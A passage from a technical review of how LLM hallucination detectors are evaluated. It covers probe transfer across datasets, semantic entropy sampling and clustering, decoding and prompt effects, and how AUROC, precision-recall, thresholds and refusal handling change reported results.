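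Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that whether a probe carries over depends mostly on the model. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 3.1 8B and all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's results reflect a weakness in the model, not the probes.

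However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and tested one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they tested layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A later layer might have succeeded on all six topics.

The layer can't explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann found reversed results in the last layers of LLaMA 30B. That model had no instruction training, which may help explain the reversal. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same test on two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before and after fine-tuning. It measures the mean score of true negated statements minus that of false ones, in standard deviations. Fine-tuning changed this difference from −1.28 to 0.69 for OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 for Apertus. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC rose from 0.18 to 0.69 for OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 for Apertus.

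Bao and colleagues found that probes succeeded on four topics with both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. But further training can make transfer worse. When Ying and colleagues tested probes trained on ordinary statements on sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 for the chat version.

### Choosing one test set

The choice of datasets can change the conclusion even when the model and method stay the same. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) gives results for BioMistral-7B, a medical model, on two sets of exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA) and two sets of questions about research papers (the artificial and expert-labelled parts of PubMedQA). In the table, each row is a test dataset and each column is a training dataset.

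| Tested on | Trained on MedMCQA | Trained on MedQA | Trained on PubMedQA, artificial | Trained on PubMedQA, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.722 | 0.647 | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| MedQA | 0.614 | 0.661 | 0.474 | 0.494 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 0.632 | 0.774 | 0.954 | 0.764 |
| PubMedQA, labelled | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.737 | 0.868 |

A detector trained on artificial PubMedQA scores 0.954 on that dataset but 0.474 on MedQA, and a researcher comparing the two scores would conclude that it doesn't transfer. A detector trained on MedQA scores 0.661 on that dataset and 0.774 on artificial PubMedQA, so it appears to transfer perfectly. The results differ because artificial PubMedQA is much easier. Compared with a detector trained on the test dataset, the transferred detector loses almost the same amount on MedQA (0.19) as on artificial PubMedQA (0.18).

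*Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. On question answering, the AUROCs were between 0.837 and 0.943, higher than on RAGTruth for three of the four models. HaluEval's invented answers may be easier to detect. On summaries, the AUROCs were only 0.643 to 0.704, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

The features a detector uses also affect how well it transfers. *TriLens* (2026) compares SAPLMA with a detector based on how uncertain each layer's next-word prediction is. Across four benchmarks, mean AUROC fell from 0.778 on the training benchmark to 0.678 on the others for SAPLMA, and from 0.907 to 0.848 for the TriLens detector. One possible reason is that a few uncertainty values contain less information about a dataset's topic than the thousands of activations SAPLMA uses.

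### Which findings are compatible

The main studies differ in what they trained on, what they tested and where in the network they looked:

| Study | Training data | Test data | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | ordinary statements | negated statements | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | three new kinds of task | selected attention heads |
| Azizian and colleagues | one task, or all but one | a different task, with the model's own answers | 21 and 28 of 28 for Qwen |
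| Bao and colleagues | short factual statements | negations, compound statements and questions | one per model, such as 12 of 32 |
| Ying and colleagues | one domain, or all of them | other types of statement, and lies | 33 of 80 |
| Poulis and colleagues | one task at a time | negation, counting and arithmetic | every layer |

Most of the results are consistent. In recent models, probes that read suitable layers transfer well between simple statements of fact. Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer among general-knowledge datasets. Their results conflict with the others only if "general" transfer must also cover biology and arithmetic.

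Poulis and colleagues found similar limits on harder tasks. A probe trained on counting tasks with two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Yet their probe for one-step sums transferred to simple facts with a mean AUROC of 0.96, while Azizian and colleagues found little transfer between arithmetic and other tasks. The type of answer may explain the difference. Poulis and colleagues used prewritten equations, so their probe judged whether a given statement was true. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, so their probes could also learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, and the features that make a word problem hard are little help in predicting errors on biology questions.

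Researchers still disagree about whether enough variety in training would produce a detector that works on any new task. Liu and colleagues' 70% accuracy suggests that variety helps, but it is far from reliable detection. In Bao and colleagues' TriviaQA results, a probe trained on simple statements transferred only partially. It accepted 80% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and the share of correct answers rose from 55% among all answers to 64% among those accepted. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the right answers but also 65% of the wrong ones.

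## Sampling settings, prompts and decoding

Probes learn from labelled answers and often fail on questions unlike those they learned from. Detectors that compare several answers from the same model, such as semantic entropy, need no labels for training, but their scores depend on how many answers the researcher samples, at what temperature and with which prompt, and on how the researcher groups the answers by meaning.

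### How many answers to sample

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers have one meaning, three have another and one has a third. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which uses only the share of answers in each cluster, is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the researcher had drawn only three of these ten answers, there would be 120 possible sets:

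| Meanings among the three answers | Sets out of 120 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| all the same | 21 | 0 |
| two the same, one different | 81 | 0.64 |
| all different | 18 | 1.10 |

The average is 0.59, well below 0.90, because three answers often miss a meaning. The estimates also become noisy and often tie, which affects AUROC, whereas underestimating every question's entropy by the same amount would not. A second question, where nine of ten answers agree, has an entropy of 0.33. With three answers to each question, the first question, which is less certain, gets the higher score 62% of the time, ties 33% of the time and gets the lower score 5% of the time. If the first question's answer is wrong and the second's is right, the pair counts for about 0.79 on average in the AUROC, compared with 1 when the researcher uses all ten answers.

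More samples give a better estimate but take more compute, so sample counts are not interchangeable. An AUROC measured with ten samples is a poor guide to detection performance in a service that can generate only three.

### A Bayesian estimate from fewer samples

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, try to get more out of each sample. Their estimator starts with a belief about how probable each meaning is and updates it as answers arrive. If there are $K$ possible meanings, $c_j$ of the $N$ sampled answers have meaning $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the starting belief, the expected entropy is

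$$\mathrm{E}[h] = \psi(1+K\alpha+N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With $K=3$ and $\alpha=1$, the three rows of the table above become 0.73, 0.87 and 0.95. Their average is 0.85, close to the 0.90 from all ten answers.

However, the three values are still in the same order, so this correction alone wouldn't change the AUROC if every question had three samples and the same $K$. The improvement must come mainly from the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy must be low. The full estimator uses this constraint. It also uses 200 training questions, which need no correctness labels, to learn how many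 meanings to expect.

Ciosek and colleagues tested it on three models and four datasets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the twelve combinations.

| Samples | Bayesian | Share of answers per cluster | Answer probabilities | Length-normalised probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.745 | 0.765 |

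The Bayesian estimator's lead over the discrete version falls from 0.072 with two samples to 0.016 with five. Among the older estimators, unnormalised answer probabilities do better than the discrete version with two samples but worse with five.

The estimator can also draw more answers to questions where its entropy estimate is still uncertain. (The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed.) With this addition, it needed 59% as many samples as the older estimators to reach the same AUROC.

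The size of the gain is less certain than these figures imply, because Ciosek and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap with a cut-off of 0.5. Answer length could affect both these labels and the Bayesian estimator's scores, which would bias the comparison in the estimator's favour. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the log-likelihood of a single low-temperature answer also depends on length, yet it did worse than the one-sample Bayesian estimator on all four datasets with both Llama models.

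Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested a simpler correction by Lucas McCabe and colleagues, which estimates how many meanings the sample missed. In part, it uses

$$\hat K = \frac{KN}{N-n_1}$$

where $K$ is now the number of clusters found and $n_1$ the number of clusters with only one answer. If two of three answers agree, the formula gives three meanings, which is correct in the example. If all three agree, it gives one, so it leaves the score at zero. On seven datasets with GPT-5.4, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by at most 0.011.

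### How clustering changes the score

The same ten answers in the example could also get a different score if they were clustered differently. If the clustering model splits the group of six into four and two, perhaps because some answers give a year and others a full date, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. If it merges the groups of six and three, the entropy falls to 0.33.

Some clustering errors are plain mistakes. Ciosek and colleagues found that Farquhar and colleagues' code occasionally put two identical answers into different clusters, because the entailment model did not classify a text as entailing itself. Ciosek and colleagues corrected this before running their own experiments.

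Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by the similarity of their embeddings. They chose the similarity threshold for each dataset on separate validation data, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. A cheque amount with one wrong digit has almost the same embedding as the correct amount, so the clustering probably grouped them together.

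They also tested Von Neumann entropy, which uses the same similarities without sorting answers into clusters. It had an AUROC of 0.774 on the cheques and 0.750 on summaries of invented financial texts, where semantic entropy scored 0.492. Skipping the clustering isn't a reliable solution, though, because with GPT-4.1-mini, Von Neumann entropy scored only 0.581 on the cheques and 0.468 on the summaries.

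### Temperature

Temperature $T$ changes the probability of each possible next token from $p_i$ to

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.90. It falls to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at temperature 2. At very low temperatures the model gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, and at very high temperatures its answers vary on every question, so both extremes hide the differences between questions that the detector uses.

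Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. They report results for a classifier that combines semantic entropy or a related score with token probabilities, so the figures don't isolate semantic entropy. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the classifier's AUROC was highest at temperature 0.5 (0.700) and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it was highest at temperature 1.2 (0.706), compared with 0.634 at 0.5.

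Each dataset has about 200 questions, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The drop on AmbigQA is too large to be chance, but the difference on HotpotQA may not be real. Of the sample counts tested, from 3 to 20, ten gave the highest average AUROC across the text datasets, though the best count differed between datasets. Using more samples measures the same disagreement more precisely, so ten's advantage over twenty may also be chance.

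Six sample counts, five temperatures and five similarity cut-offs give 150 specifications for one detector on one dataset. A researcher who wants the best of them needs to choose it on questions separate from those used to test the detector. Ciosek and colleagues avoided the search by keeping the usual temperatures of 1 for the samples and 0.1 for the answer under test, since generating new answers takes a lot of compute.

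### Decoding the answer under test

The researcher also chooses a decoding method, the rule for turning the model's probabilities into text. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* compares five methods on TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied facts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps the three most probable partial answers at each step. The other three draw tokens at random, one from all tokens, one from the 40 most probable, and one from the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability.

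The study scores the answers of 37 models with metrics that assess finished text, which this report calls correctness judges. Greedy decoding and beam search produced fewer hallucinations than random sampling according to most of these metrics. Decoding method made a statistically significant difference in 17 of 18 combinations of metric and dataset, and model size did in 14. The comparison slightly favours decoding, because the study ran the same models with every method but had to compare different models to test size.

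These metrics agree on decoding, although they otherwise agree poorly. On one set of 2,950 conversational responses, a metric meant to measure factual consistency labelled all but one as hallucinated. Its F1 score was still respectable because most of the responses were hallucinated. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on an embedding metric but raised their scores from a language-model judge.

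The decoding method changes which answers are wrong and how many, and it can also change a detector's scores directly. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it lowers perplexity whether or not the answer is true. Comparing the perplexity of one paper's greedy answers with that of another's sampled answers therefore reveals little about which model hallucinates more.

### Worked examples in the prompt

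*The Illusion of Progress* tests each detector with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the mean AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels and the absolute difference between that figure and the AUROC with ROUGE labels. One detector, eRank, estimates how many independent directions the model's activations span. The table omits perplexity for Mistral because its ROUGE results look unreliable.

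| Model | Detector | AUROC, no examples | AUROC, five examples | Gap, no examples | Gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Llama | Length-normalised entropy | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.070 | 0.021 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.747 | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Llama | eRank | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.127 | 0.029 |
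| Mistral | Length-normalised entropy | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.070 | 0.018 |
| Mistral | EigenScore | 0.656 | 0.694 | 0.161 | 0.066 |
| Mistral | eRank | 0.612 | 0.697 | 0.161 | 0.132 |

With examples, the gap between the judges narrows in seven of the nine rows. It widens for semantic entropy on Llama and for length-normalised entropy on Mistral.

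The examples also change how much clustering by meaning seems to help. On Llama, semantic entropy beats length-normalised entropy by 0.143 without examples but by only 0.014 with them. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, does worse than semantic entropy without examples but better than both measures with them. A likely reason for the smaller gap between the two entropy measures is that short answers leave fewer ways to express the same meaning, so clustering has less variation in wording to remove. On Mistral, though, semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy falls only from 0.079 to 0.073.

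The two prompts also produce different answers. Llama refused far more questions when the prompt included examples, so some of the change in AUROC may come from a different mix of supposed hallucinations. Both prompts are reasonable, but a paper using only one would give a very different impression of what semantic entropy adds on Llama than a paper using only the other.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

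Benchmark designers have often checked whether rewording a prompt changes a model's overall accuracy, and have usually found little effect. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) looked at answers to individual questions instead. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions with prompts that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. They call the resulting changes in individual answers *prompt multiplicity*.

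They measure it in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. If $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $k$ under prompt $i$, and there are $n$ questions, then

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\,\mathbf{1}\big[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\big]$$

*Self-consistency* applies to a single question and is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer:

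$$SC(x_k) = P\big[G(p^i(x_k)) = G(p^j(x_k))\big]$$

Ganesh and colleagues treat a question as consistent if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If a model picks one option under 18 of 20 prompts and another under the other two, the question's self-consistency is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so it counts as both ambiguous and consistent.

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they tried 20 orders of the options. The table shows the largest model from each family.

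| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts, in points | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 29.0% | 0.43 | 52% |
| Pythia 12B | 28.2% | 0.39 | 50% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 28.5% | 0.62 | 56% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 | 31% |
| OPT 30B | 28.3% | 0.42 | 50% |

Accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point, even though five of the six models changed their answers to at least half the questions. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel out. Even if a model had an independent 30% chance of answering each of 10,000 questions correctly on every run, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be only 0.46 percentage points.

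Ambiguity sounds more alarming than it is, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt changes the model's answer. If a model departs from its usual answer on 5% of prompts, at least one of 20 prompts will produce a different answer 64% of the time. Ambiguity also rises with the number of prompts, so the figures for Med-HALT (20 prompts) and TruthfulQA (50 prompts) aren't directly comparable.

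### Do detectors find errors or inconsistency?

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether detectors separate right answers from wrong ones, or consistent answers from inconsistent ones. The detectors were perplexity, the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options, a score based on the similarity between the activations for the question and the answer, and the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. For each of the 16 models, they averaged the scores for right and wrong answers separately, and used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the averages differed systematically. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

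| Dataset | Scores with p < 0.05, right against wrong | Scores with p < 0.05, consistent against inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

They conclude that detectors find consistency, not correctness. The results support a weaker claim, because half the tests for correctness were also significant. TruthfulQA is the only dataset where all four failed. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and most of the errors there were consistent. On Med-HALT most errors were inconsistent, so a score that tracks inconsistency can find many of them.

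A small p-value also doesn't measure how well a score separates individual answers, so these tests can't be converted into AUROCs. None of the four scores compares sampled answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Ganesh and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. The model consistently answered Rosa Parks, but the correct answer is Claudette Colvin.

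Suppose a model gives this false answer with probability 0.99, and gives a true answer to some other question with the same probability. Repeated samples would look equally consistent for both questions, and drawing more would only confirm that both entropies are close to zero. Raising the temperature makes both sets of answers more varied, but the variation doesn't show which answer was false. A better clustering model doesn't help either, because the sampled answers to each question do agree.

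This limits the AUROC. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers for which all the samples fall into one cluster. Semantic entropy gives these answers a score of zero, so they can at best tie with a right answer, and ties count half. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{w}{2}$$

Pawar and colleagues found that $w$ ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. Even if semantic entropy ranked every other wrong answer perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.81 on AmbigQA or 0.51 on the summaries. Different settings can lower $w$ when the clustering is too coarse or the sample too small, but they can't make a model uncertain about a misconception it has firmly learned.

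Repeated sampling can also make an answer look more stable than it is. A detector normally uses the same prompt for every sample, so it misses cases where reordering the options would change the answer. If the system retrieves documents before answering, the detector would also reuse the same documents for every sample. Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question often changed both the documents retrieved and the answer. Sampling across several paraphrases would reveal this instability, but it would still miss errors that occur with every paraphrase.

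Token probabilities provide some evidence of hallucination when all the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues combined the uncertainty over each token with the variation in confidence between samples into a single score. Among questions whose answers formed one cluster, the median score was higher for hallucinations than for other answers on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for the other answers. An uninformative score would put 50% of them there, so token probabilities helped considerably on some datasets and not at all on others.

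## Metrics, decision thresholds and statistical error

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which don't account for the decision threshold, the share of answers that are wrong, or how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed error. A detector's usefulness to someone running a question-answering service also depends on these three things.

### One detector at two error rates

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread among right and wrong answers. The operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of right answers (the *false-alarm rate*, $F$). It then flags 46% of wrong answers (the *detection rate* or recall, $D$). If a share $\pi$ of all answers is wrong, the precision, or share of flagged answers that really are wrong, is

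$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 232 wrong answers and 50 right ones, a precision of 82%. If only 5% are wrong, it flags 23 wrong answers and 95 right ones, and precision drops to 20%.

| Measure | 50% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 10% false alarms | 46% | 46% |
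| Precision at that threshold | 82% | 20% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Best possible F1 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| F1 from flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Whether the detector is worth using depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. At the 5% error rate, the detector raises 95 false alarms and misses 27 errors. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm equals that of 365 false alarms with the detector and 500 without it. If a missed error is only three times as harmful, the totals are 176 with the detector and 150 without it.

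Two detectors with the same AUROC can also suit different purposes. Suppose detector A scores 60% of wrong answers above every right answer but can't distinguish the rest from right answers. Detector B scores 60% of right answers below every wrong answer but can't distinguish the rest from wrong answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.80.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 10% false alarms | 64% | 25% |
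| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 88% | 38% |

A service that can check few answers should use A, and one that must catch nearly every error should use B. One of the metrics in *D²HScore* (2025), the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, would favour B.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that two models with the same score on RAGTruth made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider (a model that picks a verdict instead of writing text) both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers left unflagged. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of correct answers, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At those rates, in 1,000 answers with 50 errors, Perplexity Decider would miss 16 errors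 and raise 30 false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol would miss 3 and raise 274. The two models score the same because, at this error rate, balanced accuracy gives one missed error the same weight as 19 false alarms.

For a detector that outputs only yes or no, balanced accuracy and AUROC are the same number, which puts it at a disadvantage against detectors with graded scores. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 for TokenHD-8B, which gives each token a graded score. It led the best critic, a model that only marks tokens as wrong or not, by 0.04 to 0.09. If scores are normally distributed, reducing TokenHD's own output to yes or no would lower its AUROC by about 0.08, even at the best threshold. The paper calls the difference in output a genuine difference in capability. That is fair if users would only get yes-or-no verdicts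 from the critics, but the lead doesn't show that TokenHD is better at recognising errors.

### Precision–recall area and F1

The same paper prefers precision–recall area to AUROC because hallucinated tokens are rare within an answer. A small false-alarm rate can then produce more false alarms than correct detections, which lowers precision but hardly affects AUROC. But precision–recall areas from datasets with different error rates aren't comparable, because a detector that scores at random gets an area equal to the dataset's error rate.

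*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) shows how misleading precision–recall area can be when hallucination rates differ. The detector RadFlag had a precision–recall area of 0.731 on one medical model, which hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, and 0.393 on another model, which hallucinated in 44.1%. Its AUROCs were 0.370 and 0.453, so it did worse than chance on both models, and worse on the one where its precision–recall area was higher.

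Changing the correctness judge also changes the error rate. In *The Illusion of Progress*, replacing ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini lowered semantic entropy's precision–recall area on Mistral's TriviaQA answers from 0.808 to 0.510, which the paper reports as a 58.3% drop. AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.707. The share of answers labelled wrong fell from 71% to 35%, so a random detector's precision–recall area would have fallen by even more than semantic entropy's. Much of the size of the larger drops in precision–recall area comes from this change in the error rate, although the paper treats them as further evidence against ROUGE.

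F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on both the error rate and the threshold. In Aiersilan's study of compressed models, one detector measured how often five sampled answers matched exactly. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, its AUROC was at about chance level with both Llama (0.500) and Qwen (0.502), but its F1 was 0.678 with Llama and 0.010 with Qwen. The detector gave nearly every item the same score, so the threshold put almost all of them in one class, and F1 depended on which class that was.

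### Setting thresholds evenly

Aiersilan used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for probes. For the other detectors, he used the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. He mentions no separate data for choosing this threshold, so he presumably chose it using the same answers he used to measure accuracy.

A threshold chosen that way makes a useless detector look slightly useful, because some threshold nearly always separates the classes a little by chance. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a useless detector's expected accuracy is about 0.53 on 400 answers and 0.56 on 100. EigenScore's results fit this closely. Its mean AUROC across the 12 combinations of model and dataset was 0.500, and its mean accuracy was 0.534. Chance performance is expected here, because EigenScore used new samples instead of the prewritten answers it was supposed to assess. With Llama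 on TruthfulQA, it had an AUROC of 0.433 but an accuracy of 0.528 and an F1 of 0.681.

The uneven rule favoured the detectors that lost, so it doesn't undermine Aiersilan's conclusion that probes did better, but it did make the probes look worse than they were. On a set of simple invented statements, the linear probe for Llama had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 0.933, so a better threshold would have classified nearly every statement correctly. When detectors perform more similarly, an uneven rule could change which one scores higher.

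The meaning of a fixed threshold of 0.5 also depends on how often answers are wrong. If a probe is well calibrated on training data in which half the answers are wrong, a score of 0.5 means that an answer from similar data is as likely to be wrong as right. In a service where only 5% of answers are wrong, the same score means a 5% chance of error, and even odds require a score of 0.95.

The usual remedy is to choose every detector's threshold by the same rule, on data separate from the test set. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) sets each threshold on 100 validation samples and then freezes it, and *HalluScan* (2026) reports F1 at a threshold chosen on a validation split. Thresholds chosen on small validation sets are imprecise. If an operator picks a threshold that flags 10 of 100 correct answers, the estimated false-alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3 percentage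 points.

Researchers can also use the test labels to decide whether a high score means an answer is right or wrong. Li and colleagues' main table for OpenHalDet contains more than 500 AUROCs. Dozens lie between 0.50 and 0.55, but none is below 0.50. Useless detectors should fall below 0.50 about half the time, so the evaluation probably reversed some scores after comparing them with the labels. Reversing scores whenever the AUROC is below 0.50 would give a useless detector an expected AUROC of about 0.55 on 100 answers, half of them wrong.

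### What to do with refusals

Whether a researcher counts refusals as hallucinations, as in *The Illusion of Progress*, or excludes them, as in OpenHalDet, can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Consider six replies, scored by their length and by semantic entropy:

| Reply | Length in words | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0.33 |
| Right | 4 | 0.61 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0.69 |
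| Refusal | 9 | 0 |
| Refusal | 9 | 0 |

The model refuses every time it gets either of the last two questions, so the semantic entropy is zero. The AUROCs under three rules are:

| Refusals count as | Length | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| excluded | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| hallucinations | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| not hallucinations | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Semantic entropy is perfect if the researcher excludes refusals, but it loses to a word count if refusals are hallucinations.

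In general, if refusals make up a share $r$ of the supposed hallucinations, the AUROC is

$$A = (1-r)\,A_{\text{wrong}} + r\,A_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and $A_{\text{refusal}}$ compare right answers with wrong answers and with refusals. For Llama's SQuAD answers with five examples in the prompt, $r$ was 0.27. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 on real errors could therefore get anything from 0.55 to 0.82, depending only on how it scores refusals.

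Excluding refusals fits the definition of a hallucination better, but models refuse different questions, so two models' AUROCs are then computed on different sets of questions. If a model refuses whenever it is unsure, the only errors left to detect are confident ones, which are harder to find.

### How much an AUROC varies by chance

Even with every choice settled, another sample of questions would give a different AUROC. For $n_W$ wrong and $n_R$ right answers, a standard approximation to the standard error is

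$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_W\,n_R}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For 500 answers and an AUROC of 0.80:

| Share wrong | Wrong answers | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 27% | 135 | 0.025 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.039 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 4% | 20 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

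The number of examples in the rarer class limits how precise the estimate can be. With 20 wrong answers, the standard error would still be about 0.06 even if the researcher added a million right ones.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports 80 experiments, generally with 500 answers each. The median share of wrong answers was 27%, and the lowest, on TriviaQA and CoQA, was 4%. The paper's detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), combines the average and maximum of the model's uncertainty at each token. On TriviaQA with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, CES had an AUROC of 0.636 (standard deviation 0.073) and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.668 (standard deviation 0.066). The paper ranks semantic entropy third and CES fourth on these answers, but the difference of 0.032 is too small relative to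 the standard deviations to support that order.

Combining 80 experiments reduces the noise. CES had a higher AUROC than six other low-compute scores in 43 of them, but a count of wins doesn't measure their size. The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for perplexity, a difference too small to matter in practice even if it is real. Villani and colleagues also compared 44 ways of combining the token uncertainties, and their formula ranked best. If they chose it for that reason, the choice alone could account for a lead of 0.001.

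They also used the same answers to build CES's reference distribution, which shows how uncertain the model normally is, and to compute the AUROCs. The resulting bias is probably small, because a version of CES that builds the reference from all the answers, without using their labels, did as well as the version that uses only right answers. A more flexible detector could gain far more from being fitted to its test data.

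When two detectors score the same answers, their errors partly cancel, so a researcher should calculate the uncertainty of the difference directly. Liu, Xue and colleagues did this with a paired bootstrap, resampling the test items 2,000 times and comparing the models on each sample. Perplexity Decider led jev, another decision model, by 3.9 points on factual contradictions (95% interval 1.5 to 6.4) and by 0.1 points on RAGTruth (95% interval −1.4 to 1.6).

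Some checks are weaker than they look. For every AUROC above 0.85, Hussain and Kantarcioglu redrew the test set 1,000 times, and also shuffled the test labels 30 times to see whether the AUROC fell to chance. Redrawing the test set without retraining the probe ignores variation from the training data. Shuffling the test labels gives an average AUROC of 0.5 for any detector, so it can't expose a flawed one. Shuffling the training labels and refitting the probe could, because a high AUROC would then mean that information had leaked from the test data.

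### The "45.9%" drop

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers when GPT-4o-mini labels replace ROUGE labels. Even if the doubtful starting value of 0.852 is right, the percentage depends on what the researcher divides by:

| Detector | AUROC | Fall | Divided by the lower AUROC | Divided by the higher AUROC | Share of the margin above 0.5 |
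|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.268 | 45.9% | 31.5% | 76% |
| EigenScore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.204 | 30.4% | 23.4% | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.107 | 14.7% | 12.8% | 32% |

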